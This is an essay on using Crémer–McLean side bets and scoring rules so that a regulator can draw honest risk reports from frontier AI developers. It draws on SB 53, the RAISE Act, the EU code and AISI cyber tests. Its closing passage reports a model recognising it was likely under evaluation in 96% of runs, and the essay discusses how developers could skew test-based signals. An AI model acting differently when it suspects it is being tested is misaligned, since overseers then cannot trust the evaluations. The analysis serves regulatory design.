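# Side bets on an AI developer's risk reports: when a regulator can use them to learn what the developer knows

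## What the developer knows and why it may not say so

A company that trains an advanced AI model learns things about the model's dangers that outsiders haven't seen. Its staff ran the tests, reviewed the failures and know which safeguards they would rely on. A regulator deciding whether the model needs more protection depends largely on the company's reports, but reporting a high risk may force the company to pay for extra safeguards or delay the release. Economists have long studied this problem in auctions, insurance and public procurement, where one side of a deal has private information and may gain by misstating it.

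One remedy is the side bet, a payment that is attached to a report and depends on a later outcome. Its expected value is zero for a developer who reported truthfully. In the 1980s the economists Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean proved that a seller can use such bets to learn what bidders know without paying them for it, provided that bidders with different information hold sufficiently different beliefs about the outcome that settles the bets. Their theorem is about auctions, and applying it to an AI developer and its regulator is mostly an extension of their work. How useful the extension is depends on what developers report now and what they stand to gain by slanting those reports.

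### What a risk report contains

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists information that developers of the most capable ("frontier") models could give governments. The information on risks includes the results of safety tests before and after release, incidents and near misses, and evidence of dangerous abilities such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The list also covers safeguards, including occasions when they failed. Such reports would narrow what the paper calls an "inherent information deficit between industry and government".

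The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), for general-purpose AI models, has a detailed version of such a document, the Model Report. The developer uses it to explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable, describe its safeguards and their limitations, and state what access its internal and external testers had. The developer also outlines its plans for developing the model over the next six months. If the regulator asks, the developer must hand over random samples of the inputs and outputs from a test.

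A regulator can check some of the claims in a developer's risk report by repeating a test. Other claims are judgements, such as how likely the model is to contribute to a serious incident, or whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out what it can do. A developer can slant these judgements without changing any test scores.

### Duties to report in December 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

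New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires similar reports, imposes the same ban, and sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has adopted the same penalties and will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

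*Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that following the EU code is optional because developers may show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. Signatories give regulators a Model Report by the time a model goes on the market, and update it at least every six months for their most capable models. The act's penalty clause, on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission's power to impose these fines began on August 2, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

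*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious proposals in the US Congress, none of them law. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, the MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The White House also has a nonbinding accord with leading developers, under which they are to hire external safety auditors by the end of December (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

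### Types, reports and rents

In the economic theory, a developer's *type* is everything it privately knows or believes that matters for the contract, including its beliefs about its model's risks. Two companies with identical models have different types if only one has run a revealing test. (They might also interpret the same test differently, which raises a separate difficulty.) A *report* is the developer's statement of its type, true or false. The *contract* is the regulator's announced rule that sets, for each report, which safeguards the developer must add and who pays whom. It can be a statute or a signed agreement.

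Write U(r, t) for the money that a developer of type t expects to end up with if it reports r. A contract has *incentive compatibility* when no type gains by reporting falsely:

U(t, t) ≥ U(r, t) for every type t and every report r.

It meets the *participation constraint* when each type expects to do at least as well by accepting the contract as by refusing it. If refusing leaves type t with U₀(t), the condition is:

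U(t, t) ≥ U₀(t) for every type t.

Under the present rules, a developer can decline to sign the EU code and show compliance some other way. It could also, in principle, escape New York's act by keeping its models out of the state, since the act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly there. A regulator that offers too demanding a contract will lose the developers it wanted to learn from.

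An *information rent* is the difference between what the developer gets under the contract and what it would get from a regulator who already knew its type. *Full surplus extraction* means that the regulator gets the decision it would choose if it knew the type, and the developer keeps no information rent. The phrase comes from the theory of selling, where the surplus is money that a seller would like to take from buyers. Here the surplus is the information rent, but a safety regulator's purpose is to get the right safeguards on the right models, not to collect the rent. Zero rent matters to the regulator because acting on the developer's knowledge then costs no more than if the regulator already had it.

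### A running example

In this illustrative example, a low-risk developer puts the chance of a serious incident at 10% if it releases its new model without extra safeguards, and a high-risk developer puts it at 30%. Each knows its own figure, but the regulator knows neither. A developer that reports "high" must add safeguards that cost it $40 million, while one that reports "low" faces no further requirements. A developer that refuses to take part can't release the model, which would cost either type more than $40 million.

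The regulator has good reason to treat high-risk and low-risk models differently. Suppose the safeguards would prevent the incident altogether. They would then save the public, on average, 30% of the harm an incident would do if the model is high-risk and 10% if it is low-risk. If that harm is between about 133 and 400, spending 40 on safeguards is worthwhile only for the high-risk model.

If the regulator simply asks for an honest answer, the low-risk developer has no reason to lie. The high-risk developer pays 40 if it tells the truth and nothing if it reports "low", so it gains 40 by lying. That 40 is its information rent, and the regulator also gets the wrong decision. Charging every developer the same fee to file a report changes nothing, because the fee falls on honest and false reports alike. Payments that depend on the report do better, though only up to a point:

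| Rule | Developer's result after "high" | Developer's result after "low" | Gain from reporting "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for honesty | −40 | 0 | 40 |
| Fee of 10 on every report | −50 | −10 | 40 |
| Fee of 40 on "low" reports | −40 | −40 | 0 |
| Payment of 40 for "high" reports | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every figure in the table is the same for both types because the safeguards cost each of them 40. In the last two rows, both types are indifferent between lying and telling the truth. If the regulator slightly underestimates the cost of the safeguards, both report "low", and if it slightly overestimates the cost, both report "high". Even when the estimate is exact, the fee on "low" reports makes an honest low-risk developer pay 40 that a fully informed regulator would not charge. The payment for "high" reports gives the high-risk developer its rent of 40 in cash.

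The rent adds up across an industry. With ten developers, three of them high-risk, paying for "high" reports would cost the regulator 120 if everyone answered honestly. It could save that money by ordering safeguards for all ten, which would cost the seven developers who did not need them 280, or by ordering none, which would leave three dangerous models without protection. A regulator with a small budget is likely to drift towards one of these blanket rules. Paying is also awkward because the money goes to whoever reports a dangerous model.

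Penalties for false statements are the obvious alternative, but they need to be large enough to outweigh the gain from a false report. California's maximum of $1 million for a violation would cut that gain only from $40 million to $39 million, even if the state caught every false report. A California Assembly committee analysis records that the maximum was reduced from $10 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the same reduction for first violations in New York. A $10 million fine would still have left a gain of $30 million. European fines could be large enough. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million for a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, and it would outweigh the gain if the chance of having to pay it were above about 13%.

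It is harder to prove that a developer lied than to set a large fine for lying. In the example, the false statement is in effect "we put the chance at 10%". A high-risk developer that says this believes there is a 70% chance of no incident, in which case nothing would contradict its report. An incident would not prove that it lied either, because honest low-risk developers also have incidents. If the two types were equally common and all reported "low", a quarter of the incidents would happen to developers that had told the truth. California's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith rightly protects those developers, but it also protects a dishonest one whose figure looks defensible.

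An internal memo giving the figure as 30% would be strong evidence, and California law also protects employees who disclose serious dangers. A company that expects such scrutiny can avoid writing the figure down and say less in public. In a forum discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one participant argued that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason not to talk about catastrophic risk at all. Mandatory reports limit that response, but California does not require them to include a probability, so a developer can comply without committing itself to 10% or 30%. Penalties for misleading statements seem better suited to misstated test scores than to misstated judgements.

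The economist Roland Fryer suggested a different approach in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2026, which the blogger aritang summarises. Regulators would let companies choose between lighter rules with full transparency to a certified auditor, and no transparency with strict liability for harm, where penalties match the cost to society. A risky company that posed as a safe one would face ruin when the auditor examined it, so it would choose liability and thereby reveal that it was risky. On either track, what a company pays depends on something that happens after it chooses, either an auditor's finding or an actual harm. Nothing in the table above has that feature. The two developers in the example agree about the cost of every fee and safeguard and differ only in how likely they think an incident is, so a rule that separates them has to make payments depend on the incident or on something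 related to it. Aritang also warns that some companies do not know whether they are risky or safe, and no set of choices can solve that problem.

### Three meanings of "correlated beliefs"

Writers often say that such schemes need "correlated" beliefs or information. The word can refer to three different relationships, and one may hold in a regulator's case without the others.

In the running example, the developer's type is correlated with an outside signal. The high-risk developer thinks an incident is three times as likely as the low-risk developer does, so the two would accept different odds on it. A later test by an independent laboratory could also be used as the signal if a high-risk developer expected its model to fail more often than a low-risk one did. If both types put the chance of failure at 10%, the test result would not help tell them apart, even if it revealed a lot about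 the model.

A developer's type may also be correlated with what other developers know, because companies use similar methods and a danger that appears in one company's model may soon appear in another's. Suppose a developer that has found its own model high-risk thinks it 60% likely that a rival has found the same, while a low-risk developer thinks it 20% likely. The rival's report is then evidence about the first developer's type. Regulators have several companies to compare, since the White House accord covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). But a rival may have its own reasons to understate the danger in its report.

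Finally, the hazards themselves may be correlated. A hazard is one kind of risk, such as cyber misuse or biological misuse, and a model that is dangerous in one way may be more likely to be dangerous in another. Suppose that 10% of all models could give serious help with a biological attack, but that the share is 40% among models that could give serious help with a cyberattack. Anyone who learned that a model was dangerous for cyber misuse should then worry more about biological misuse. This correlation is a fact about models, and every developer might agree on it, whatever it privately knew about its own model. Two hazards can be almost perfectly correlated even if every developer type assigns the same probability to anything the regulator will observe.

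## How a side bet separates honest from false reports

In the running example, a side bet can turn the two developers' disagreement about the chance of an incident into a difference in money. Suppose the regulator attaches one to the report "low". A developer that makes this report receives $20 million if no serious incident occurs within an agreed period, and pays $180 million if one does. The report "high" carries no bet, only the duty to add safeguards costing $40 million. (A bet on incidents would be of little use there anyway, because the safeguards prevent them.)

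A low-risk developer puts the chance of an incident at 10%. In millions of dollars, it expects to win 0.9 × 20 = 18 and to lose 0.1 × 180 = 18, so it expects to break even. A high-risk developer that reports "low" expects to win 0.7 × 20 = 14 and to lose 0.3 × 180 = 54. Its net expected loss of 40 equals the cost of the safeguards it avoids.

| Developer and report | Safeguards | Expected result of the bet | Total |
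|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk, reports "low" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-risk, reports "high" | −40 | no bet | −40 |
| High-risk, reports "high" | −40 | no bet | −40 |
| High-risk, reports "low" | 0 | −40 | −40 |

At these stakes, the high-risk developer does equally well by lying or telling the truth. Stakes of 21 and 189 would make the lie cost it 42, so it would do better to be honest.

Unlike a flat fee on "low" reports, the bet costs honest low-risk developers nothing on average, however large it is, so the regulator can raise the stakes if it is unsure what the safeguards cost. If it suspects that they might cost 50 rather than 40, it can set the stakes at 30 and 270. A high-risk developer that lies then loses 60 on average, while an honest low-risk one still loses nothing. To set the stakes, the regulator needs to know that the two possible beliefs are 10% and 30%, but not which one the developer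 holds.

The stakes follow from three numbers. Let p be the honest developer's probability of an incident, q the higher probability held by the developer that might imitate it, and G the gain from lying. The smallest bet that works is:

receive G × p / (q − p) if there is no incident,

pay G × (1 − p) / (q − p) if there is one.

The gap between the winning and losing payoffs is therefore G / (q − p), which is 40 / 0.2 = 200 in the example. If the high-risk developer put the chance of an incident at 12% instead of 30%, the difference in beliefs would be a tenth as large, so the bet would have to be ten times as large, with stakes of 200 and 1,800.

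These formulas come from work on procurement. Riordan and Sappington (1988), in *Optimal contracts with public ex post information*, studied a buyer dealing with a single seller that privately knows its own costs. After the two sign a contract, a public signal correlated with those costs appears. Danau and Vinella (2016), in *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design*, restate the resulting bets, and their formulas give exactly 20 and 180 for the figures above. They suggest that for a regulated firm, the signal could be the performance of a similar firm or the result of an audit. The signal has to be hard information, meaning that the two sides can write an enforceable contract on it. It is an extension of this work to use a developer's beliefs about its model in place of a seller's costs, and an incident as the public signal.

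### The general theorem

The idea appeared earlier in work on auctions. Crémer and McLean (1985), in *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist*, gave sufficient conditions for a seller to extract the full surplus from buyers whose valuations may depend on one another's characteristics. Their 1988 paper, *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, established exactly when a seller of a single object can earn as much as if it knew what every bidder would pay.

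McAfee and Reny (1992), in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, extended the result. Their explanation starts with an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them, and the winner's profit is the difference between that value and the price. To recover that profit, the seller asks each bidder to choose an entry fee from a menu before the auction. The size of each fee depends on what the other bidders bid. Bidders with different valuations expect different bids from their rivals, so they prefer different fees, and the seller can design the menu so that each bidder's preferred fee equals its expected profit. Whichever fee they choose, bidders still do best by bidding what the object is worth to them.

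For this to work, the bidders' beliefs must satisfy *convex independence*: no type's belief about the settling signal is a weighted average of the other types' beliefs. A "belief" here is a list of probabilities, one for each possible outcome of the signal. Write πₜ(k) for the probability that type t gives to outcome k. Convex independence says that no type r has a belief of the form

πᵣ(k) = Σ wₜ πₜ(k) for every outcome k,

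where the sum runs over the types other than r, and the weights wₜ are non-negative and add up to one.

The proof is short and also shows how to build the bets. *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2019) gives it for one agent and any signal with finitely many outcomes. In a regulator's terms, the proof has three steps.

The first step is to treat each type's belief as a point. If the signal has three outcomes, all possible beliefs fit inside a triangle, and the weighted averages of any group of beliefs fill the shape that the group's points enclose. By convex independence, the point for the type that would honestly make report r lies outside the shape enclosed by all the others, so a straight line can be drawn through it with every other type's point on the same side. With more outcomes, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent,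 a *hyperplane*, and a standard theorem guarantees that one exists.

Second, turn the line into a bet. The expected value of a bet is the sum of its payments, each multiplied by the probability of the outcome that triggers it. The beliefs at which a bet is worth exactly zero therefore form a straight line. On one side of the line the bet has a positive value and on the other side a negative one. So the regulator can choose payments bᵣ(k) for report r such that

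Σ πᵣ(k) bᵣ(k) = 0 for the honest type r,

Σ πₜ(k) bᵣ(k) < 0 for every other type t,

where the sums now run over the outcomes.

Third, the regulator scales up the bet. Let G(r, t) be what type t would gain by falsely reporting r if there were no bets, and L(r, t) what it expects to lose on the bet just constructed. If the regulator multiplies all the payments by α, the bet is still worth zero to the honest type, while a liar's expected loss becomes α × L(r, t). With finitely many types, the ratio G(r, t) / L(r, t) has a largest value. If α is at least that large, G(r, t) − α × L(r, t) is never above zero, so no type gains by falsely reporting r.

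Repeating these steps for every report gives an incentive-compatible contract. Honest developers earn no information rent, because each receives what a fully informed regulator would give it plus a bet with an expected value of zero. They also accept the contract if they would have accepted those terms without the bet. In the running example, a bet that pays 1 if there is no incident and costs 9 if there is one has an expected value of zero for the low-risk developer and −2 for the high-risk one. The high-risk developer would gain 40 by lying, so the bet is multiplied by α = 20 and now pays 20 or costs 180.

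Convex independence can hold even when the types disagree only slightly. Lopomo and colleagues note that almost every combination of beliefs satisfies it when the signal has at least as many outcomes as there are types. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) lists the theorem's other assumptions: a common prior, a fixed and finite number of types, risk neutrality and no limited liability. Each is doubtful for an AI developer. Even when they all hold, a regulator can have trouble when one type's beliefs lie between those of other types.

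### Three developers and a yes/no signal

Suppose there is also a medium-risk developer, which should adopt safeguards costing 10. The high-risk developer's safeguards still cost 40, and the low-risk developer needs none. The settling signal is now whether the model passes or fails an independent laboratory's test without any of these safeguards. The low-, medium- and high-risk developers put the chance of failure at 10%, 20% and 30% respectively.

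The difficulty is designing a bet for the report "medium". Without a bet, a high-risk developer gains 30 by reporting "medium", because it spends 10 on safeguards instead of 40. For an honest medium-risk developer to break even on average, a bet that pays 60 if the model passes must charge 240 if it fails. A high-risk developer then expects to lose 0.3 × 240 − 0.7 × 60 = 30 on the bet, which is just enough to cancel its gain from lying. But a low-risk developer expects to win 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 240 = 30 on the same bet. It would report "medium", spend 10 on safeguards it didn't need, and come out 20 ahead. Reversing the bet, so that it pays out when the model fails, would reward the high-risk developer for lying.

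No choice of stakes avoids this. A belief of 20% is halfway between 10% and 30%, so any bet's expected value to the medium-risk developer is halfway between its expected values to the other two. If that value is zero and one of the other two expects to lose money, the third must expect to make money. Any yes/no signal has this problem once there are three types, because one of the three probabilities always lies between the other two or equals one of them.

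The defect is harmless if one of the neighbours already has enough reason to avoid the medium report. If the medium safeguards cost 30 instead of 10, a high-risk developer gains only 10 by reporting "medium", and a bet of 20 against 80 deters it. The low-risk developer would expect to win 10 on that bet but would have to spend 30 on safeguards, so it stays honest. Riordan and Sappington found the general condition for a seller with three possible costs, and Danau and Vinella restate it. Translated to this case, the high-risk developer's gain from the false report, divided by the low-risk developer's loss from it, must be no larger than the ratio of the corresponding differences in probability. Here both differences are 10 percentage points, so the high-risk developer's gain must be no larger than the low-risk developer's loss, which is true when the medium safeguards cost 20 or more.

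A signal with more outcomes can also solve the problem. Suppose the laboratory adds a grade for models that fail only in part, and the developers hold these beliefs:

| Developer | Pass | Partial failure | Full failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Medium-risk | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| High-risk | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The chances of full failure are still 10%, 20% and 30%. But the medium-risk developer now has the highest chance of a partial failure, so the regulator can attach a bet to the medium-risk report that pays the developer 180 for a partial failure and charges it 120 for either of the other grades. The medium-risk developer expects 0.4 × 180 − 0.6 × 120 = 0. The low-risk and high-risk developers each expect 0.3 × 180 − 0.7 × 120 = −30, so with medium safeguards at 10, neither gains by imitating the medium-risk developer. The joint outcomes of two hazards can also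 provide the extra grades.

Extra grades do not help if the middle developer's beliefs fall between the other two's because it knows less. Suppose it has not yet run the tests that would tell it whether its model is low-risk or high-risk, and thinks the two equally likely. Its belief about the laboratory's grade is then the average of the two informed developers' beliefs: 50% for a pass, 30% for a partial failure and 20% for a full one. Its belief about any other test or incident the regulator might choose is also the average of theirs, because the developer's ignorance doesn't affect how the model behaves. Convex independence therefore fails for this developer, and the blogger aritang's warning about companies that do not know whether they are risky or safe applies directly. Whether such a company can still report honestly depends on what each level of safeguards costs.

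In *Elicitability*, Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2023) make the general point, mainly through the example of a pharmaceutical company that reports to a regulatory agency on how often a new drug works. The agency can run only a small trial of its own. They observe that Crémer and McLean's condition in effect requires the company to know the answer exactly, which excludes companies that are unsure to varying degrees. AI developers surely vary in how unsure they are about the dangers of a new model, so this seems to me a more serious restriction than the number of grades on a test.

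### Why an ordinary scoring rule is not enough

Statisticians have a simpler way to reward honest forecasts. A *proper scoring rule* pays a forecaster according to the probability it stated and what then happened, and the forecaster expects the highest payment when it states what it believes. The best-known version is quadratic. If a developer states a probability r that its model will fail a test, it receives

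K × [1 − (r − x)²],

where x is 1 if the model fails and 0 if it passes, and K sets the size of the stakes. A developer that believes the probability is p loses K × (p − r)² on average by stating r instead.

Return to two types, which put the chance of failure at 10% and 30%, and to safeguards costing 40. A high-risk developer that states 10% loses 0.04 × K, so K must be 1,000 to cancel its gain from lying. Honest developers then expect to receive 910 if they are low-risk and 790 if they are high-risk. The regulator can't afford such sums, so it has to take most of the money back, and there is no good way to do that:

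- If it charges every developer 790, the low-risk one keeps a rent of 120.
- If it charges every developer 910, the high-risk one pays 120 on top of its safeguards and may refuse the contract.
- If it charges 910 for a "low" report and 790 for a "high" one, honest developers break even on the score. But a low-risk developer that reports "high" expects a score of 870. It makes 80 after the charge, spends 40 on safeguards it doesn't need, and ends up 40 better off than if it had been honest.

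A scoring rule makes honest reporting the developer's best choice but gives the regulator little control over how much each honest type receives. Azrieli and colleagues say this is why Crémer and McLean did not use one. Crémer and McLean instead design a separate bet for each report, so that every honest type expects to gain exactly zero from its bet.

Scoring rules remain useful when convex independence fails, if the regulator is willing to leave the developer some rent. What the regulator can learn from them depends on the signal. In the drug example, Azrieli and colleagues show that an agency with one trial patient can get the company to reveal its average estimate of how often the drug works. With two patients, the agency can also learn the variance, a measure of how unsure the company is. No finite number of patients lets it learn the company's median estimate. By analogy, a regulator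 could learn from a bet on a single pass-or-fail result that a developer puts the risk at 20%, but not whether that figure came from months of testing or a guess.

### A continuous range of types

A developer's probability of an incident could be 10%, 11.3% or anything in between. With a yes/no signal, every type's belief is an average of other types' beliefs, except for the two types at the ends of the range. McAfee and Reny found that, with richer signals, the regulator can leave every type with an arbitrarily small rent if and only if convex independence holds for averages over a continuous range, meaning that no type's belief is a mixture of other types' beliefs. The regulator can then choose any margin, say $10,000, and construct a finite menu of bets that leaves no type with a rent above it.

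Correlation between the type and the signal doesn't guarantee this, even when it is strong and orderly. McAfee and Reny give an example with a type t between 0 and 1 and a signal s between 0 and 1, where the probability density of the signal is

f(s | t) = 1 + (2s − 1)t.

If s is a danger score from a test, riskier types expect higher scores. But the formula is linear in t, so type 0.4's belief is a mixture of 60% type 0's belief and 40% type 1's. All the types' beliefs lie on a single line, as they did with the pass/fail test, even though the score can take infinitely many values. If the density is t × sᵗ⁻¹ instead, the beliefs curve away from the line, and a menu of payments that depend on the score and its square is enough to separate honest from false reports.

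The small remaining rent comes from the third step of the proof. With finitely many types, the ratio of the gain from lying to the loss on the bet has a maximum. In a continuous range, each type has neighbours with almost identical beliefs. These neighbours gain almost nothing by imitating it, but they also lose almost nothing on the bet, and the ratio may grow without limit. The regulator can then deter all the distant types and leave the close neighbours a small rent.

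For some time it was unclear whether an infinite menu could remove that last bit of rent, but Lopomo and colleagues show that sometimes it can't. In their counterexample, the beliefs of all the types form a curve that starts at type 0, bulges outwards and ends at type 1. The shape it encloses has one straight edge, which joins the two ends and runs smoothly into the curve. The only line that touches type 0 and keeps every other type on one side runs along this edge, so it also passes through type 1. Any bet that is worth zero to type 0 and does not reward the types along the curve is therefore worth zero to type 1. If type 1 has more to gain, it imitates type 0 and keeps the difference. Tilting the line slightly deters type 1 but leaves a small rent for the types nearest to type 0.

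A safety regulator has little reason to care about a rent of $10,000, and more reason to care whether the reports are accurate. Lopomo and colleagues point out that leaving almost no rent does not ensure that each type picks the contract designed for it. A developer might expect to earn a few dollars more from a contract designed for a developer with similar beliefs, and the regulator would then learn only roughly what the developer believed. That is enough to choose between two or three levels of safeguards, unless the developer is close to the threshold between levels.

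### How often the condition holds

If nearly any correlation lets a principal learn private information for free, it is hard to explain why private information is so valuable in practice. Economists have therefore argued about whether convex independence is the normal case or a special one.

Zvika Neeman raised the main objection in 2004. Full extraction requires that an agent's beliefs reveal its preferences, but two agents may hold the same beliefs and want different things. Suppose two developers both put the chance of an incident at 30%, but safeguards would cost the first 40 and the second 60. If an incident would do 160 of harm, the safeguards prevent an expected 48, so a fully informed regulator would require them only from the first developer. That developer can avoid them by claiming its costs are 60, and no bet can stop it, because the two developers value every bet identically.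 To get the right decision, the regulator has to pay the first developer at least 40 or charge the second a fee it would not owe under full information. A regulator might be able to audit spending on safeguards, but the cost of delaying a release is harder to check.

Heifetz and Neeman proved that this kind of overlap rules out full extraction in auctions, and then argued that such overlap is the usual case. They considered a seller who is unsure which of two models describes the bidders. If beliefs reveal preferences in only one of the models, they do not reveal them in any mixture of the two. So if even one model with overlapping types is possible, the models that permit full extraction make up a negligible part of all the mixtures. Crémer and McLean reached the opposite conclusion because they fixed the number of types in advance, and a mixture of two models can have more types than either.

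This standard is strict. A regulator that gave a 1% chance to the model with overlapping types would count as having lost full extraction, even though it might still extract everything from the developers in the other 99% of cases. Chen and Xiong (2013), in *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction*, used a topological definition of "typical" and found that full extraction is typical after all, which roughly means that a small change to any model is enough to produce one that permits it. Gizatulina and Hellwig (2017), in *The generic possibility of full surplus extraction*, reached a similar conclusion for a broader class of models. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2022), in *Uncertainty and robustness of surplus extraction*, then found that full extraction is neither typical nor untypical when the designer knows only that each type's belief lies within a set.

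The running example suggests why the topological results offer a regulator little comfort. If two developers both put the chance of an incident at 30%, and the second one's belief changes to 30.1%, a bet can now separate them. But with a gain from lying of $40 million and a difference in beliefs of 0.001, the payouts for winning and losing must differ by $40 billion. In *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Information*, Babaioff, Kleinberg and Paes Leme (2012) found the same problem for a company that sells data, where payments can become unboundedly large when buyers' beliefs come close to violating the condition. A regulator needs to know how far apart the beliefs of actual developers are, and neither side of the dispute tries to measure that.

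### When developers consider only some lies

All of these results assume that every type would consider every false report. *Full Surplus Extraction and Consideration Sets* (Pastrian, 2025) drops that assumption and lets each type consider imitating only some of the others. Extracting the full surplus then requires only that each type's belief differ from every average of the beliefs of the types that might imitate it. If this weaker condition fails, then for some gains from lying, no contract that relies on truthful reports can extract the full surplus.

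In the example with the pass/fail test and medium safeguards costing 10, the bet of 60 against 240 deterred high-risk developers from reporting "medium" but attracted low-risk ones. If low-risk developers would never consider that report, the bet works. If only the medium-risk developers refused to misreport, the bet would still fail, because the problem is that others imitate them. Two developers with the same beliefs but different costs also cause no problem, as long as neither considers posing as the other.

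Pastrian expects people to overlook some lies mainly because they have limited attention, citing consumers who fail to compare insurance policies or electricity suppliers. An AI company that stood to make $20 million from a false report would probably notice. But Pastrian's model also covers agents that can't make certain reports convincingly because they lack the evidence, and a regulator can create that situation by requiring evidence. It could accept a "medium" report only from a developer that submitted a dangerous result from its own tests, along with samples of the AI model's outputs that the regulator could reproduce. A low-risk developer would have no such result to submit, so the regulator would need the bet only to deter high-risk developers.

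## Settling the bet on test results, incidents or other developers' reports

The outcome that settles a side bet is useful if different types of developer assign it different probabilities and a developer can't easily change it after reporting. Government tests, incidents and rivals' reports all come at least partly from outside the developer, but they meet these two conditions to different degrees.

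### Government tests

On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The models had to break in without human help, and AISI had not planted a weak route for them to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

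These results bear on how OpenAI rates its own models' cyber capability. The top level in its safety policy is "Critical", which applies to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI's results support the rating on the second criterion, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains.

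In a side bet, the developer's judgement must come before the independent result. According to *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026), OpenAI had rated Astra Critical by September 2. That was three months before AISI published its findings. The dates were closer for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI tested a pre-release version from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI published its rating on November 17. A bet on that rating would have had to close before the testing began, because a developer that learns the result first can choose whichever report wins.

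Developers could hold very different beliefs about such a test. Suppose a developer with a model like Astra puts the chance of a successful break-in at 95%, and one with a model like Sol puts it at 5%. To cancel a $40 million gain from lying, the regulator would need stakes of only about $2 million and $42 million, compared with $20 million and $180 million for the bet on incidents in the running example.

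This advantage disappears once every model of interest passes. Both Astra models beat Zero Energy each time, so a bet on success or failure could not tell their developers apart if they were different companies. Finer measurements would help. Constantin gives the median time and cost of a successful run as 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An outside security company's tests also leave room for differences: in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the "Easy" challenges, 30% of the "Medium" ones, 39% of the "Hard" ones and none of the "Elite" ones. (Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so a regulator should set stakes from measured success rates and not from the labels.)

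Partial progress is another possible signal. AISI's earlier network, The Last Ones, required a model to complete 32 steps. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts but completed an average of 22 steps. The number of steps completed has 33 possible values, from 0 to 32, so it may satisfy convex independence where a pass/fail result cannot.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test. The results therefore measure what a model can do without safeguards, not how well the safeguards work. Two developers might have equally capable models, but only one privately knows that its safeguards are easy to bypass. Both would expect the same result from Zero Energy, so a bet on that result could not distinguish them. To do that, the regulator would need to settle the bet on a test of the safeguards themselves.

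The contract also has to specify the test precisely. Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, and that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. Suppose an error of this kind raised a low-risk developer's chance of losing the bet from 10% to 20%. If the developer stood to win 20 or lose 180, it would lose 20 on average. It would still have reported honestly, because it could not have foreseen the error, but it would have good reason to contest the bill.

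The result also depends on which version of the model is tested. A later saved version of Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If a single attempt settled the bet, the developer could halve its chance of a damaging result by handing over the earlier version.

Developers have more influence over some private evaluations. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, discloses that it drafted a summary of its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. Anthropic could also veto or redact an outside review of its August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing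 and that they expected later reviews to have different terms. If a signal is used to settle the bet, the developer must not be able to veto it. With a veto, a high-risk developer that reported "low" would win 20 in 70% of cases and cancel the result in the rest, so lying would earn it 14 on average, in addition to letting it avoid the safeguards.

### When the model recognises the test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) appeared a day after the Zero Energy results. In 96% of runs of one test it covers, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

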